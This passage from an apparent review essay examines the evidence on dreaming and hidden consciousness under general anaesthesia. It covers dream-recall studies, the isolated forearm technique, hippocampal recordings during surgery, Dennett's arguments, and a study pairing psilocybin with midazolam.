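Brice and his colleagues defined a dream as any experience, apart from awareness, that the patient could recall and thought had happened between the start of anaesthesia and the first moment of consciousness afterwards. This definition covers a passing thought as well as a story with characters. It also relies on the patient to judge when the experience happened, without a clock to check. Sikka, Hu and Heifets found a definition of dreaming in only 13 of 141 clinical studies, and at least one study counted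 dreams as a type of awareness.

### How often people recall a dream

Few patients in large clinical studies recall a dream. The biggest study, with 19,575 patients, found a rate of 3 to 6 per cent, and the next two largest found 3 and 8 per cent. Experiments on volunteers often find 40 to 80 per cent. The table gives the lowest and highest rates that Sikka, Hu and Heifets found for each drug among adults.

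| Drug | Patients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0–95% | 44–100% |
| Propofol | 0–64% | 0–77% |
| Dexmedetomidine | 3–41% | 36–93% |
| Xenon | no figure | 0–70% |
| Volatile anaesthetics (inhaled vapours such as sevoflurane) | 0–60%, mostly 3–8% | 11–60% (sevoflurane only) |

Each range combines studies that differed in much more than the drug. With xenon, for example, 7 of 10 volunteers reported experiences in one experiment, but in another, which compared xenon with propofol and ketamine, none of 6 recalled a dream. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Ketamine led to more dream reports than the comparison drug in 5 of 7 clinical studies. Every clinical study in which at least 65 per cent of adults recalled dreams used ketamine or its relative etoxadrol. Propofol led to more dream reports than other drugs in 7 of 13 studies and to fewer in one. Dexmedetomidine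 lowered recall in 3 of 4 clinical studies, in which patients usually received it with other drugs, but raised recall in 3 of 5 experiments on volunteers.

### What the dreams are like

Most anaesthesia dreams are pleasant and ordinary. Patients describe dreams of friends and family, work, holidays or a day at the beach. Some dream about the hospital or their surgery, generally without distress. Ninety of the adult clinical studies gave details of mood or content, and only nine of these found more unpleasant dreams than pleasant ones. Patients who rated their dreams on standard scales tended to rate them as vivid and meaningful but not particularly strange.

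Ketamine dreams are stranger. In them, people float or fly, see intense colours and distorted shapes, or feel that they have left their bodies, and some dreams are about death. Nightmares were rare with every drug but seemed more likely with ketamine. Many patients still liked their ketamine dreams.

Propofol also disconnects people from their surroundings, so disconnection alone probably doesn't explain the strangeness of ketamine experiences. But the comparison is imperfect because ketamine wears off slowly. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports that none of the volunteers who became unresponsive on S-ketamine, one of the drug's two mirror-image forms, could be interviewed straight after the infusion, because the drug was still affecting them. Some of the floating and colours that people describe may therefore come from when they were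 awake but still drugged.

The way researchers ask about content can also make different experiences look alike. In Stanford University's *Anesthesia dreams show promise for treating PTSD* (2026), the anaesthetist Boris Heifets says anaesthesia dreams score about as high on the Mystical Experience Questionnaire as experiences on a fairly strong dose of psilocybin. He takes this as a sign that propofol can produce psychedelic-like experiences. But he says the dreams tend not to be bizarre and are not like hallucinations. If a dream about a family holiday and a psilocybin trip can get the same score, the score is weak evidence that the experiences were similar.

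### Waking volunteers to ask them

Surgical patients usually receive several drugs and wake up in a busy room, often in pain. Researchers at the University of Turku in Finland have avoided these problems by giving single drugs to healthy volunteers.

In the first of three experiments in *Consciousness lost and found*, Noreika, Jylhänkangas and colleagues (2011) gave 40 men dexmedetomidine, propofol, sevoflurane or xenon, ten men per drug. They increased each man's dose until he no longer opened his eyes on command, then stopped the drug and waited until he did so again. After recording his brain activity for five minutes, they asked him to describe everything that had gone on in his mind since the anaesthetic began. They asked again 10 to 30 minutes later. Most of the men on dexmedetomidine and propofol came back a month later for a second session, bringing the total to 58 sessions.

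The men reported experiences from 34 of the 58 sessions (59 per cent). They did so after 14 of 19 sessions with dexmedetomidine, 7 of 19 with propofol, 6 of 10 with sevoflurane and 7 of 10 with xenon. One man on dexmedetomidine reported playing football, then becoming a pirate and going swimming. Another, on sevoflurane, dreamed that one of the nurses in the laboratory had been suspended from her job. A man on propofol dreamed of a trip in eastern Europe, and said he could still hear that the researchers were there.

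These interviews took place after the drug had stopped, so the men could have dreamed while it wore off. In *Dreaming and awareness during dexmedetomidine- and propofol-induced unresponsiveness*, Radek, Kallionpää and colleagues (2018) therefore tried to wake people while the infusion was still running. They gave dexmedetomidine to 23 volunteers and propofol to 24, raised the dose until the person stopped responding, and then tried to rouse them without lowering it. They roused 18 people on dexmedetomidine and 10 on propofol. If someone became unresponsive again at the same dose, they repeated the procedure. Finally, they raised the concentration by 50%, stopped the infusion and interviewed the person on recovery.

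Of the 93 interviews, 84 per cent included an experience from a period of unresponsiveness (90 per cent with dexmedetomidine and 74 per cent with propofol). Dreams appeared in 86 per cent of the reports. With both drugs, people reported much the same things during the infusion as after recovery. Radek and colleagues describe awareness of the surroundings as rare and linked to brief arousals, but Sikka, Hu and Heifets put it at 22.6 per cent for dexmedetomidine in this experiment. That figure suggests that a fair number of these volunteers were only lightly sedated.

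Katja Valli and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, part of the same project as the brain scans by Scheinin and colleagues. Thirty-nine men lay in a scanner and heard ten sentences at a time, some of which ended in a word that made no sense. They squeezed one of two handles to show whether the ending fitted, and counted as unresponsive only if they answered none of the ten. A researcher then called each man's name and nudged his shoulder. If he came round, the researcher asked whether he had dreamed. The full interview followed about seven and a half minutes later, after another scan.

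The men recalled specific content in 53 of the 76 interviews (70 per cent). In another seven they gave a white report, meaning they felt they had experienced something but couldn't recall what, and in 16 they recalled nothing. Of the 53 reports with content, 33 included dreaming (62 per cent), 47 included memory incorporation (89 per cent) and three included awareness of the room (6 per cent). Many reports fell into more than one category. One man reported that his girlfriend was sitting next to him on the bed in the scanner room, talking about their holiday plans.

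The girlfriend must have been a dream. The bed is harder to classify, because the man had seen it before the drug took hold but was still lying on it. Valli and colleagues attributed such details to memory unless the participant could not have expected them, which is why they found so little awareness. They admit that some of these reports may have come from a faint awareness of the room. The true rate of connected consciousness in the experiment could therefore be as low as 6 per cent of the reports or much higher.

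About 18 weeks later, after a night without sleep, most of the same men slept in the scanner, and the researchers woke them from non-REM sleep (the stages outside rapid eye movement sleep). They recalled specific content in 64 per cent of 73 awakenings, and 79 per cent of these reports included memory incorporation, so people evidently dream about the laboratory without a drug too. Valli and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the two states resemble each other. But the men answered the same questions in the same scanner both times, which weakens this evidence, because any tendency of the interview to draw out mentions of the room would have affected both sets of answers.

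The high rates in volunteers also depend on who could be woken. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity*, the researchers could interview 18 of 20 unresponsive people on dexmedetomidine, 11 of 15 on propofol, and only 11 of 30 on sevoflurane. In the first round of Valli's experiment, the men who could not be woken had about twice as much of the drug in their blood as the others. Interviews during an infusion therefore come mostly from the more lightly sedated volunteers, and it is unknown what the rest would have reported.

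### Why the rates differ so much

The usual explanation for the low rates in clinical studies is that researchers ask too late. *Dreaming during anaesthesia in adult patients* (Leslie and Skrzypek, 2007) puts recall at about 22 per cent when interviewers ask immediately and about 6 per cent when they ask later. But these figures come from different studies, and repeated interviews with the same patients show much less forgetting. *Dreaming during anaesthesia in patients at high risk of awareness* (Leslie, Myles and colleagues, 2005) followed 2,385 patients, of whom 4.2 per cent reported a dream two to four hours after surgery and 3.4 per cent a month later. In a Hungarian trial, 98 of 270 patients recalled a dream ten minutes after recovery and 84 did so at an hour. If delay accounts for most of the gap, patients must forget most of their dreams within the first few minutes of waking. That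 is plausible, since people forget ordinary dreams quickly, but part of the gap probably has other causes.

Volunteers generally receive much less of the drug than surgical patients. The men on sevoflurane in Noreika's experiment breathed about half the concentration that stops half of patients from moving when a surgeon makes an incision. Within the experiments, the amount of drug has not predicted recall well, even though lighter sedation ought to allow more experience or better memory. Valli and colleagues found no difference in blood levels between men who recalled something and men who didn't. In their propofol group, the men who reported dreams after the first awakening had higher levels than those who reported only other content.

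Other drugs that surgical patients receive can also affect how often they report dreams. Benzodiazepines, which many patients get before surgery to calm them, were associated with fewer reports in 4 of 11 studies of adults, and opioid painkillers in 5 of 17. The remaining studies found no clear effect in either direction.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fifteen times in Valli's experiment, a man answered "no" to the short question about dreams but then described the laboratory in the full interview. The men may not have thought of this as a dream, or they may have drifted off again during the scan in between, or been influenced by a direct question about whether they had experienced anything related to the room. Without these 15 interviews, the share with content would fall from 70 to 50 per cent. Five times, a man answered "yes" at first but recalled nothing a few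 minutes later.

People also differ in how well they remember dreams. In six of the eight adult studies that examined dream recall at home, patients who often recalled dreams were more likely to report one after anaesthesia. This is one of the most consistent findings in the scoping review, and it suggests that a good part of the variation between patients comes from differences in memory rather than in the drug's effects.

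Sikka, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Multicomponent Protocol to Promote Dreaming during Surgical Anesthesia*, changed several of these conditions at once for 474 surgical patients. Staff told patients beforehand that they might dream, used propofol for the last part of the anaesthetic, monitored the brain's electrical activity as the drug wore off, tried to keep patients undisturbed for at least ten minutes before waking, and asked about dreams immediately afterwards. Of the 452 patients interviewed, 69 per cent reported a dream. The quiet period was difficult to maintain in a working operating theatre. Among the 57 patients who received every part of the protocol, 93 per cent reported a dream, compared with about 66 per cent of the others.

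Surgical patients can therefore report dreams as often as volunteers do, and the usual figure of 3 to 8 per cent depends more on how researchers ask than on how many patients have dreams to report. The study can't show which step made the difference, because it had no group without the protocol and didn't randomly assign patients to the ten quiet minutes. Silence might give patients more time to dream, or it might protect the memory of a dream they would have had anyway. Patients who have just heard that dreams are likely may also be readier to call a vague impression a dream.

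### Suggestions before anaesthesia

The Hungarian trial, *Dreaming under anesthesia* (Gyulaházi, Redl and colleagues, 2016), directly tested the effect of suggestion in 270 patients having surgery on the mouth, jaw or face. Just before the anaesthetic, a member of staff talked 190 of them through about five minutes of relaxing and imagining they were in their favourite place. Some of these patients had worked out the scene the day before. The other 80 received no suggestions. The interviewers did not know which group each patient was in.

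Ten minutes after recovery, 43 per cent of the suggestion group recalled a dream, against 20 per cent of the control group. Two psychologists compared the dreams with what the patients had imagined and found that the content matched in 73 per cent of cases. Some matches would arise by chance, because patients often dream about family and holidays. But chance is unlikely to explain the result, because loved ones featured in 45 of the 82 dreams in the suggestion group and only 3 of the 16 in the control group.

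Gyulaházi and colleagues think that the sleeping brain was processing recent memories, much as people who play the computer game Tetris all day dream about it. Alternatively, a patient who imagines a beach while the drug takes effect may later remember the beach, forget that she imagined it on purpose, and conclude that she dreamed it. This is harder to rule out when the dream closely resembles the exercise. Under either explanation, the setting before an anaesthetic can shape what people say afterwards, as the panic button did in Orne and Scheibe's experiment.

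Other studies support this. The scoping review lists four in which staff suggested a favourite place to adult patients, and recall rose in three of them. In the fourth, which used ketamine, the suggestion made dreams more pleasant but did not change how many people reported them. Experiments with volunteers can be influenced in the same way. Noreika's team gave the men the interview questions in advance, and acknowledges that some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

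### When the dreams happen

Patients who report a dream after an operation usually cannot tell whether they had it under deep anaesthesia or in the last few minutes, when most of the drug had gone. The timing matters because a dream under deep anaesthesia would mean that a deeply anaesthetised brain can support experience, while a dream in the last few minutes would be unsurprising, like one during a nap.

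Anaesthetists long suspected a third possibility, that dreams occur when the anaesthetic becomes too light during the operation and the patient is close to waking. Real Health's *Dreaming During Surgery Does Not Indicate Inadequate Anesthesia* mentions that some patients are distressed by the same fear. Researchers can check this with the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from electrodes on the forehead, with lower values indicating deeper anaesthesia. If light anaesthesia caused the dreams, dreamers should have had higher readings during surgery. But of the 11 clinical studies in the scoping review's table, seven found no relation and four found more dreams in patients with lower readings.

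Light anaesthesia may still explain some dreams, particularly in patients already at high risk of awareness. In a randomised trial by Leslie, Myles and colleagues, 2.7 per cent of patients given BIS-guided anaesthesia reported a dream at the first interview, compared with 5.7 per cent of those given routine care. The difference disappeared at later interviews. Leslie and Skrzypek also regard a minority of dreams, those that include sounds or sensations from the operation, as near misses for awareness.

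Sikka, Hu and Heifets argue that dreaming is not a sign of inadequate anaesthesia, because dreamers are no more likely than other patients to have been aware. The BIS readings support their claim better than this comparison does. The largest studies found awareness in only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of patients, so a study of 300 people would include about one case on average and could hardly detect a link between dreaming and awareness. The review is also inconsistent, because its text cites a study of 6,991 patients as evidence against a link, but its table of outcomes lists the same study as finding one and calls the evidence insufficient.

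If the dreams don't come from lapses during surgery, they probably occur during recovery. Leslie, Skrzypek and colleagues (2007) concluded this from a study of 300 patients, because the dreams resembled those of ordinary sleep and were unrelated to the depth of anaesthesia in almost all cases. The length of the anaesthetic made no difference to dream recall in 11 of 12 adult studies, which also suggests that the dreams occur during recovery, since longer operations might be expected to produce more dreams if people dreamed throughout. Gyulaházi and colleagues also noticed that patients who later reported dreams had often smiled or cried while coming round, or made movements that fitted the dream, such as pressing a foot down as if on an accelerator.

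As one of their patients was waking, the anaesthetist asked whether he could hear her. He answered that he had been at an excellent party, but a woman kept disturbing him with tiresome questions. The staff know when they questioned him, so at least that part of the dream must date from recovery.

Recordings of brain activity mostly fit this picture. Leslie, Sleigh and colleagues (2009), in *Dreaming and Electroencephalographic Changes during Anesthesia Maintained with Propofol or Desflurane*, found that in the five minutes before the interview, dreamers had more fast activity and fewer spindles (short bursts of rhythmic waves) than other patients. This resembles REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most, and the researchers concluded that the dreams occurred just before waking. But according to the scoping review, the same study also found more fast activity in dreamers 13 to 17 minutes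 before they woke. The pattern may mean that these patients were dreaming, or only that their brains were better able to store a dream.

Forgetting makes nearly all of this evidence ambiguous. If dreams fade within minutes, patients will report mostly the last one they had, even if they had been dreaming for hours. Long operations would then yield no more reports than short ones. In two studies, patients with higher BIS readings on waking reported more dreams, which could mean that they had been dreaming in a lighter state or that they were alert enough to remember. Four of ten studies found more dreams in patients who came round faster. This is some evidence against the view that dreams arise during recovery, because a fast recovery leaves less time for dreaming, but it also leaves less time for forgetting. The data from surgical patients support the claim that the dreams they *report* come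 mainly from recovery, but provide little evidence about whether they also had earlier dreams and forgot them.

The volunteers whom researchers woke during a constant infusion are better evidence that people can dream while a drug keeps them unresponsive, because the drug wasn't wearing off. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* points out that the experiences reported in Noreika's earlier experiment may date from the time volunteers spent at low drug levels while researchers gradually raised the dose. This objection partly applies here too. Waking people a second time without changing the dose helps, because they don't pass through the low doses again before they next become unresponsive. But Valli and colleagues obtained only two such interviews with propofol, against 14 with dexmedetomidine, from which people are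 easier to rouse.

Noreika and colleagues used BIS readings to try to work out when the experiences occurred. Five men on dexmedetomidine reported an experience in only one of their two sessions. Their average reading while unresponsive was 59 in the sessions with an experience and 47 in those without, whereas the readings before and after the unresponsive period did not differ. This suggests that the experiences arose while the men were unresponsive. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from only five men, and the three participants who reported an experience in only one of their two propofol sessions showed the opposite tendency.

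Waking people repeatedly at a steady dose narrows the time in which an experience could have happened. Casey and colleagues therefore used this method to compare reports with brain activity in the last 20 seconds before each awakening. The dating still depends on people describing their most recent experience. A sound that turns up in a dream, as the anaesthetist's question did, would date the dream directly. Radek and colleagues played emotional sounds to unresponsive volunteers. Afterwards, those on dexmedetomidine recognised 42 per cent of the sounds and those on propofol 15 per cent, but nobody mentioned the sounds when describing their experiences.

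## Responses made during anaesthesia

A patient who squeezes someone's hand on request during an anaesthetic provides immediate evidence about consciousness, whatever they remember later. Many surgical patients could not do this even if they were awake, because anaesthetists often give a muscle relaxant, a drug that paralyses the body, before passing a breathing tube into the windpipe. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) traces the solution to the 1970s, when the anaesthetist Tunstall found a way to keep the relaxant out of one forearm.

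### The isolated forearm technique

The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2*, a plan for one site of an international study, describes the procedure. The researchers accept only patients who can follow the commands while awake. Staff put a blood pressure cuff around the forearm that has no drip in it, and the anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic. Before the patient receives the muscle relaxant, staff inflate the cuff to 50 millimetres of mercury above the patient's systolic blood pressure. Blood can no longer enter the forearm, so the relaxant paralyses the rest of the body but that hand can still move.

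A researcher then says the patient's name and asks them to squeeze the researcher's hand. The anaesthetist inserts the breathing tube, which is stimulating enough to rouse some patients. Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher starts another set of commands, which takes less than two minutes and may include squeezing twice if in pain. The staff also stimulate a nerve electrically to check that the hand can still move, because if the relaxant had reached it, it would stay still even if the patient heard the commands. They deflate the cuff after 20 minutes, and interview the patient within a day and again a week later.

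### How many patients respond, and how many remember

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and an international team tested 260 adults at six sites. The anaesthetists chose the drugs as they normally would, so some patients received only intravenous drugs and others also breathed an anaesthetic vapour. Twelve patients (4.6 per cent) squeezed on command after the tube went in, and five of them squeezed again to signal pain. The team questioned 253 patients after surgery, and none remembered anything from the operation. Responders were on average 12 years younger than the others, and half of them showed signs of bodily stress, compared with 2.4 per cent of non-responders.

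Because younger patients had responded more often, a second study focused on them. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), Richard Lennertz, Sanders and colleagues tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals in six countries. Thirty-seven of them (11 per cent) responded after the tube went in, and nearly half of these signalled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, but one patient clearly remembered the surgery. Thirteen per cent of women responded, compared with 6 per cent of men. The university overstates this difference when it describes women as three times more likely to respond, a figure that comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 2.7.

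Patients were also less likely to respond if they received anaesthetic continuously until the tube went in. Anaesthetists sometimes give only a single dose to put the patient to sleep, followed by the relaxant and then the tube. That dose wears off quickly, so the patient may be only lightly anaesthetised when the tube goes in.

Older studies found much higher rates. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues pooled 22 studies of 1,131 patients in *Isolated forearm technique* (2018). Of these patients, 393 (35 per cent) responded at some point before or during surgery. Without Sanders's study, which is one of the 22, the rate is 44 per cent. Results ranged from none of 68 patients in one study to 47 of 50 in one group of another. Linassi and colleagues judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens too light, and only seven of the studies were randomised trials, so the pooled rate is a poor guide to how often patients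 respond in ordinary surgery. Monitoring the brain did not reliably prevent responses. In one study, 16 of 22 patients responded although the anaesthetist was aiming for a BIS reading of 55 to 60, which is within the recommended range.

Far fewer patients remember being aware during anaesthesia than respond during it. The University of Auckland estimates that one or two in 1,000 remember, so responses were at least 20 times as common in Sanders's study and at least 50 times as common in the study of young adults. Pandit cites a British national audit that found even lower rates of one in 8,000 among patients given a muscle relaxant and one in 136,000 among those not given one. The audit counted patients who came forward, whereas the cohort studies aimed to interview every patient.

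If all the responders were aware, nearly all of them forgot. None of the 49 people who responded in the two cohort studies remembered the command, but with so few people, the true rate of recall could be as high as 6 per cent. Linassi and colleagues found that 30 of 485 patients remembered something, but their table lists five of these patients under a study in which nobody responded. Either the test missed five aware patients or the table contains an error.

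### What a squeeze shows

Sanders, Carayannis and colleagues (2021), in *ConsCIOUS-3*, describe a deliberate response to a command as the gold standard for consciousness in humans. The patient has to hear the words, understand them and act on them, which looks like connected consciousness.

Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, argues that purposeful behaviour and experience are generally linked. When people view very faint images and rate their awareness on a scale with several levels, those who choose "no experience" identify the images no better than chance. Among brain-injured patients who follow commands or track things with their eyes, about 95 per cent also have a high PCI, a measure of how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. But neither group was under anaesthesia, and a drug might separate understanding from experience in a way that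 a faint picture does not. The PCI threshold also has the circularity that worries Nilsen and colleagues, because researchers set it using people they had already classed as conscious or unconscious.

A single squeeze could be automatic, as when someone who is mostly asleep rolls over on request. Lennertz's team partly tested this by also saying nonsense to the patients. Thirteen people squeezed after the command but not after the nonsense, and four squeezed only after the nonsense. If the meaning of the words had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20. Most of these patients were probably responding to the command, but the four exceptions suggest that some squeezes are coincidences or reactions to any voice. The true rate of command-following may therefore be somewhat below 11 per cent.

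The question about pain is a better test because a patient has to keep a condition in mind, compare it with how they feel, and squeeze twice instead of once. It is hard to see how a reflex could do that, so a double squeeze is good evidence that the patient was in pain and knew it. A patient who doesn't squeeze twice may have been comfortable or may not have followed the question. Researchers could separate these possibilities by telling half the patients to squeeze twice if they are *not* in pain.

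Pandit thinks that many patients who respond during anaesthesia are in an intermediate state, which he calls dysanaesthesia. Pandit, Russell and Wang debated this in 2015. Pandit ranked responses on a scale, from no movement to moving unprompted to alert the researcher, and argued that each rank reflects a different mental state. In the studies he reviewed, patients lay still until someone spoke to them, apart from random jerks in about 11 per cent of cases. Someone who woke during surgery and could move only one hand would surely wave it without being spoken to.

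Russell and Wang replied that the types of response are not so distinct, and that the technique rules out the higher ones. They wanted anaesthetists to treat every response as a sign of awareness, because interpreting responses too subtly could leave a patient awake during surgery.

Pandit himself suggested in 2025 that responders rarely move unprompted because researchers speak to them so often that there is little time between commands. An aware patient who has agreed beforehand to answer commands might also wait for the next one. These possibilities make the lack of spontaneous movement weaker evidence that responders are unaware. Pandit also mentions that Tunstall once "conversed" by hand signals with a largely awake woman throughout her operation, and her responses would be very hard to call automatic.

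Pandit describes dysanaesthesia as a detached state that involves some wakefulness and can leave memories, so a patient in it might notice the surgery without being alarmed. That would be a reduced form of connected consciousness. The double squeezes suggest that such a state, if it exists, doesn't always prevent pain.

Pandit reports that patients who receive no muscle relaxant never follow commands during surgery, even when they move in reaction to the surgeon. Two studies found no responders among 300 such patients, whereas the rate in Sanders's study would predict about 14. Pandit's explanation is that the brain sends the cortex copies of movement commands, called efference copies, along with information from the senses, so that the cortex can check whether the body moved as intended. A paralysed patient's body does not, and Pandit thinks this mismatch rouses the cortex. If so, muscle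 relaxants would make a lightly anaesthetised patient more alert. He admits that he formed the theory after the results were known and that it has not yet led to a testable prediction.

There are simpler explanations. When an unparalysed patient is too lightly anaesthetised, they tend to move, and the anaesthetist gives more of the drug. This happened to 24 of the 100 patients in the first of the two studies. A paralysed patient can't give that warning, and so may stay lightly anaesthetised for longer. Both cohort studies also tested patients when a tube was passed between their vocal cords, which wasn't done to the unparalysed patients. Drugged people can follow instructions without being paralysed, as the volunteers in the Turku experiments did on propofol until the dose became too high.

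Brain scans have not settled whether responders are conscious. *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia* (Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 25 healthy volunteers received propofol, an opioid and a muscle relaxant. The researchers then lowered the propofol to about a third of its earlier concentration, applied a painful stimulus and asked closed questions. Ten volunteers responded, but this does not show how often people respond in surgery, because the researchers adjusted the dose from one volunteer to the next. Among other differences, the responders had stronger connections between the brain networks for hearing and for movement. Such connections would be expected in anyone who can hear a question and move a hand in reply, whether or not they are conscious.

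### Who the test misses

The isolated forearm technique detects only people who still take in speech. A patient absorbed in a dream would lie still and look the same as one with no experience. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, researchers interviewed 40 volunteers who had been unresponsive. Of these, 24 described dreams or other disconnected experiences, and none described any awareness of their surroundings. If these reports are accurate, the isolated forearm technique would have missed all 24.

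The test would also miss a patient who feels the surgeon cutting but hears speech only as noise, or who understands the request but can't organise a movement. The published rates mostly cover the minutes after the breathing tube goes in, so they leave out anyone who became aware later. Sanders's team considers 4.6 per cent a conservative estimate of connected consciousness. It isn't an estimate of how many patients have any experience at all.

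### Hippocampal neurons that respond to stories

Speech can affect activity deep in the brain of a patient under anaesthesia. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Sameer Sheth, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues reported recordings from the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. According to ScienceAlert, they chose it because it lies deep in the brain, far from where the cortex first processes information from the senses.

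Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia* describes the patients as seven people with severe epilepsy who were about to have surgery on a temporal lobe. Their main anaesthetic was intravenous propofol. While they were anaesthetised, surgeons temporarily inserted thin probes that could record from hundreds of individual neurons at once.

Some patients under anaesthesia heard ten minutes of repeated tones with an occasional odd one. In the first few minutes, the researchers could not tell from the neurons' firing which kind of tone was playing. Later they could, because the neurons had come to respond more distinctly to the odd tones. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* calls this a form of learning or plasticity.

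Other patients heard stories from the *Moth Radio Hour* podcast. Some neurons fired more for nouns and others for verbs. The firing also reflected meaning, so the response to "cat" was closer to the response to "dog" than to the response to "pen". It also carried information about the next word. The patients later said they had no memory of the sounds or stories.

Neighbouring words in a story are related, so a neuron that responds only to the current word will carry some information about the next one. To show that the brain is predicting the next word, researchers have to find neural activity that carries more information about it than the current word already provides.

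Baylor College of Medicine concludes that understanding and predicting language do not require consciousness. That follows only if the patients were unconscious, and their lack of memory is weak evidence of this, since the responders in the forearm studies also forgot what they had heard. It is still unlikely that all seven were consciously listening. At the rate Sanders found, the chance that at least one of seven patients would respond to a command is about 28 per cent, although that rate comes from a different stage of anaesthesia. Giving forearm commands between the stories would test for consciousness more directly than interviewing patients afterwards.

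The recordings also don't show that the patients experienced the stories. A researcher may be able to tell nouns from verbs by a neuron's firing, but the brain may never use that information in a way that produces experience. Boly gives several examples of strong brain activity without a matching experience. In waking people, for instance, a magnetic pulse reliably produces a large electrical response but usually doesn't change what they experience. The patients could also have been dreaming about something else while their neurons responded to the podcast. Following a command is better evidence of experience because it shows that the brain used the words to choose an action.

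Sheth's team suggests that consciousness may depend on coordination among many brain regions, an idea close to global neuronal workspace theory, but recordings from one region can't test this. Sheth also cautions that the results may not apply to other anaesthetics, sleep or coma.

Even so, the recordings undermine the assumption that anaesthesia is a state without sensory input. A brain has to process sound well beyond the primary auditory cortex to distinguish the meanings of words. In these patients, at least some of the signal therefore got past the thalamus and the first stages of the cortex, where Cecconi and colleagues planned to look for the block. A dream under propofol can't show that a brain produces experience without sensory input, because the brain may still be receiving a great deal of it. Voices in the operating theatre could influence the dream without the patient recognising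 them as voices.

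## How drugs change the memory of an experience

None of the patients who squeezed a hand on command in the two large forearm studies remembered the command afterwards. People can forget an experience they had or remember one they never had. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described an extreme case of each in the 1970s. Later experiments with sedatives and psychedelics give some idea of how large these errors are in practice.

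### Dreams that nobody had

In *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976), Dennett challenged the ordinary view that people experience dreams during sleep and sometimes remember them on waking. He suggested that the sleeping brain might compose stories without the sleeper experiencing them, and store them like cassettes. As the person woke, one of these stories would enter their memory and convince them that they had just been dreaming. According to *The Inception Files*, this was part of Dennett's attempt to explain the mind in purely physical terms, without referring to subjective experience.

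Dennett relied partly on dreams whose plots lead up to a real event. Rosen (2013) retells two of his examples in *What I make up when I wake up*. In one, a man dreams of a duel in a saloon, and the fatal shot coincides with the sound of a car backfiring outside. In the other, an experimenter dripped water on a sleeping man's back. When the man woke, he said he had dreamed that he was singing in an opera when water fell on the soprano, and that he felt it drip on his own back as he bent over her. Because neither dreamer could have known what was coming, Dennett concluded that the brain picks a story with a suitable ending after the noise or the water arrives.

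The opera dream is weak evidence for this, because the water may have entered the dream when the soprano got wet, and the man could have dreamed the rest while it kept dripping. The duel is harder to explain this way, but it is an anecdote. People sleep through many noises, and one will occasionally fit a dream's plot by chance.

Emmett (1978), in *Oneiric experiences*, discusses a version of the idea that needs no stored stories, in which a person may have confused thoughts after waking and mistake them for memories of a dream. This is especially relevant to anaesthesia, because patients often wake up confused and still partly drugged.

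Rosen's main reply to Dennett relies on lucid dreamers, people who realise during a dream that they are dreaming. Some have learned to signal this with a series of eye movements agreed with researchers beforehand. Dennett's view that lucid dreamers merely wake with a sense of having directed the story doesn't explain how they could make the signal while asleep. If the movements were an automatic habit, Rosen argues, they should turn up in any period of sleep, but they occur only with reports of lucid dreams.

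The signals are good evidence that people can have experiences while asleep, but they don't confirm any ordinary dream report. Rosen accepts that dreams are experiences but doubts that people report them accurately. When people retell a strange story they heard while awake, they tend to leave out the bizarre parts and make the rest more logical. Dreams are stranger than most stories and fade faster, so people should retell them even less accurately. On her view, the man who reported the duel may have heard a bang in his sleep and added the saloon as he woke. The patient in the Hungarian trial who said a woman had pestered him with questions at a party could likewise have heard the anaesthetist's voice and added the party.

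The Turku researchers woke volunteers during a constant infusion of the drug. This helps to establish when an experience happened, but it doesn't answer Dennett's objection, because waking itself could trigger a false memory. A signal from a volunteer who was still dreaming, while the drug was still flowing, would be much better evidence.

### Pain that nobody remembers

Dennett described the opposite case in *Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain* (1978). As William Rapaport summarises it on AskPhilosophers (2011), a fictional drug called an "amnestic" allows a patient to feel pain, paralyses them so they can't show it, and leaves them with no memory of it. The patient lies still during the operation and afterwards says they felt nothing. Dennett also gives the real example of an anaesthetist who told him that he and his colleagues sometimes gave scopolamine, which impairs memory,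 to patients they suspected had been awake during surgery. The anaesthetist said it didn't always work.

Pain can be experienced even if it leaves no memory. A philosopher on AskPhilosophers (2005) makes a similar point about a patient who was terrified during an eye operation and later forgot it. If someone felt an instant of terror and then died, they would never form a memory of it, but few people would deny that they had been terrified. A drug that acts on memory afterwards can't change whether the terror occurred, because that depends on what happened at the time.

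This reply assumes that the terror occurred, which we know in Dennett's case only because he stipulates it. With real patients, someone has to ask during the operation whether they are in pain. The isolated forearm technique lets patients answer by squeezing with one hand. A patient who squeezes twice to signal pain and later remembers nothing comes close to Dennett's case.

### Psilocybin with a sedative that blocks memory

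The closest experimental test of an experience without a later report combined psilocybin with midazolam, a benzodiazepine that calms people and stops them from forming new memories. In *Co-administration of midazolam and psilocybin*, Nicholas, Banks and colleagues (2024) gave both drugs to eight healthy volunteers to find out whether psilocybin improves mood through the experience itself or through people's memory of it.

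According to MedPath's *Pilot RECAP Study in Healthy Volunteers*, the immediate aim was to find a dose of midazolam that would let people have a psychedelic experience and then forget it. Each volunteer took 25 milligrams of psilocybin, a full dose by the standards of clinical trials, and received repeated injections of midazolam. The researchers aimed for mild to moderate sedation so that people could still answer questions, which were repeated during the session. They set the threshold for amnesia in advance.

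The volunteers described a conscious psychedelic experience during the session, but their memory of it was later partly impaired. Those who had received more midazolam, or forgotten more, tended to find the experience less important and insightful, and to report less improvement in well-being. An interviewer who met them only afterwards would have underestimated what they had experienced.

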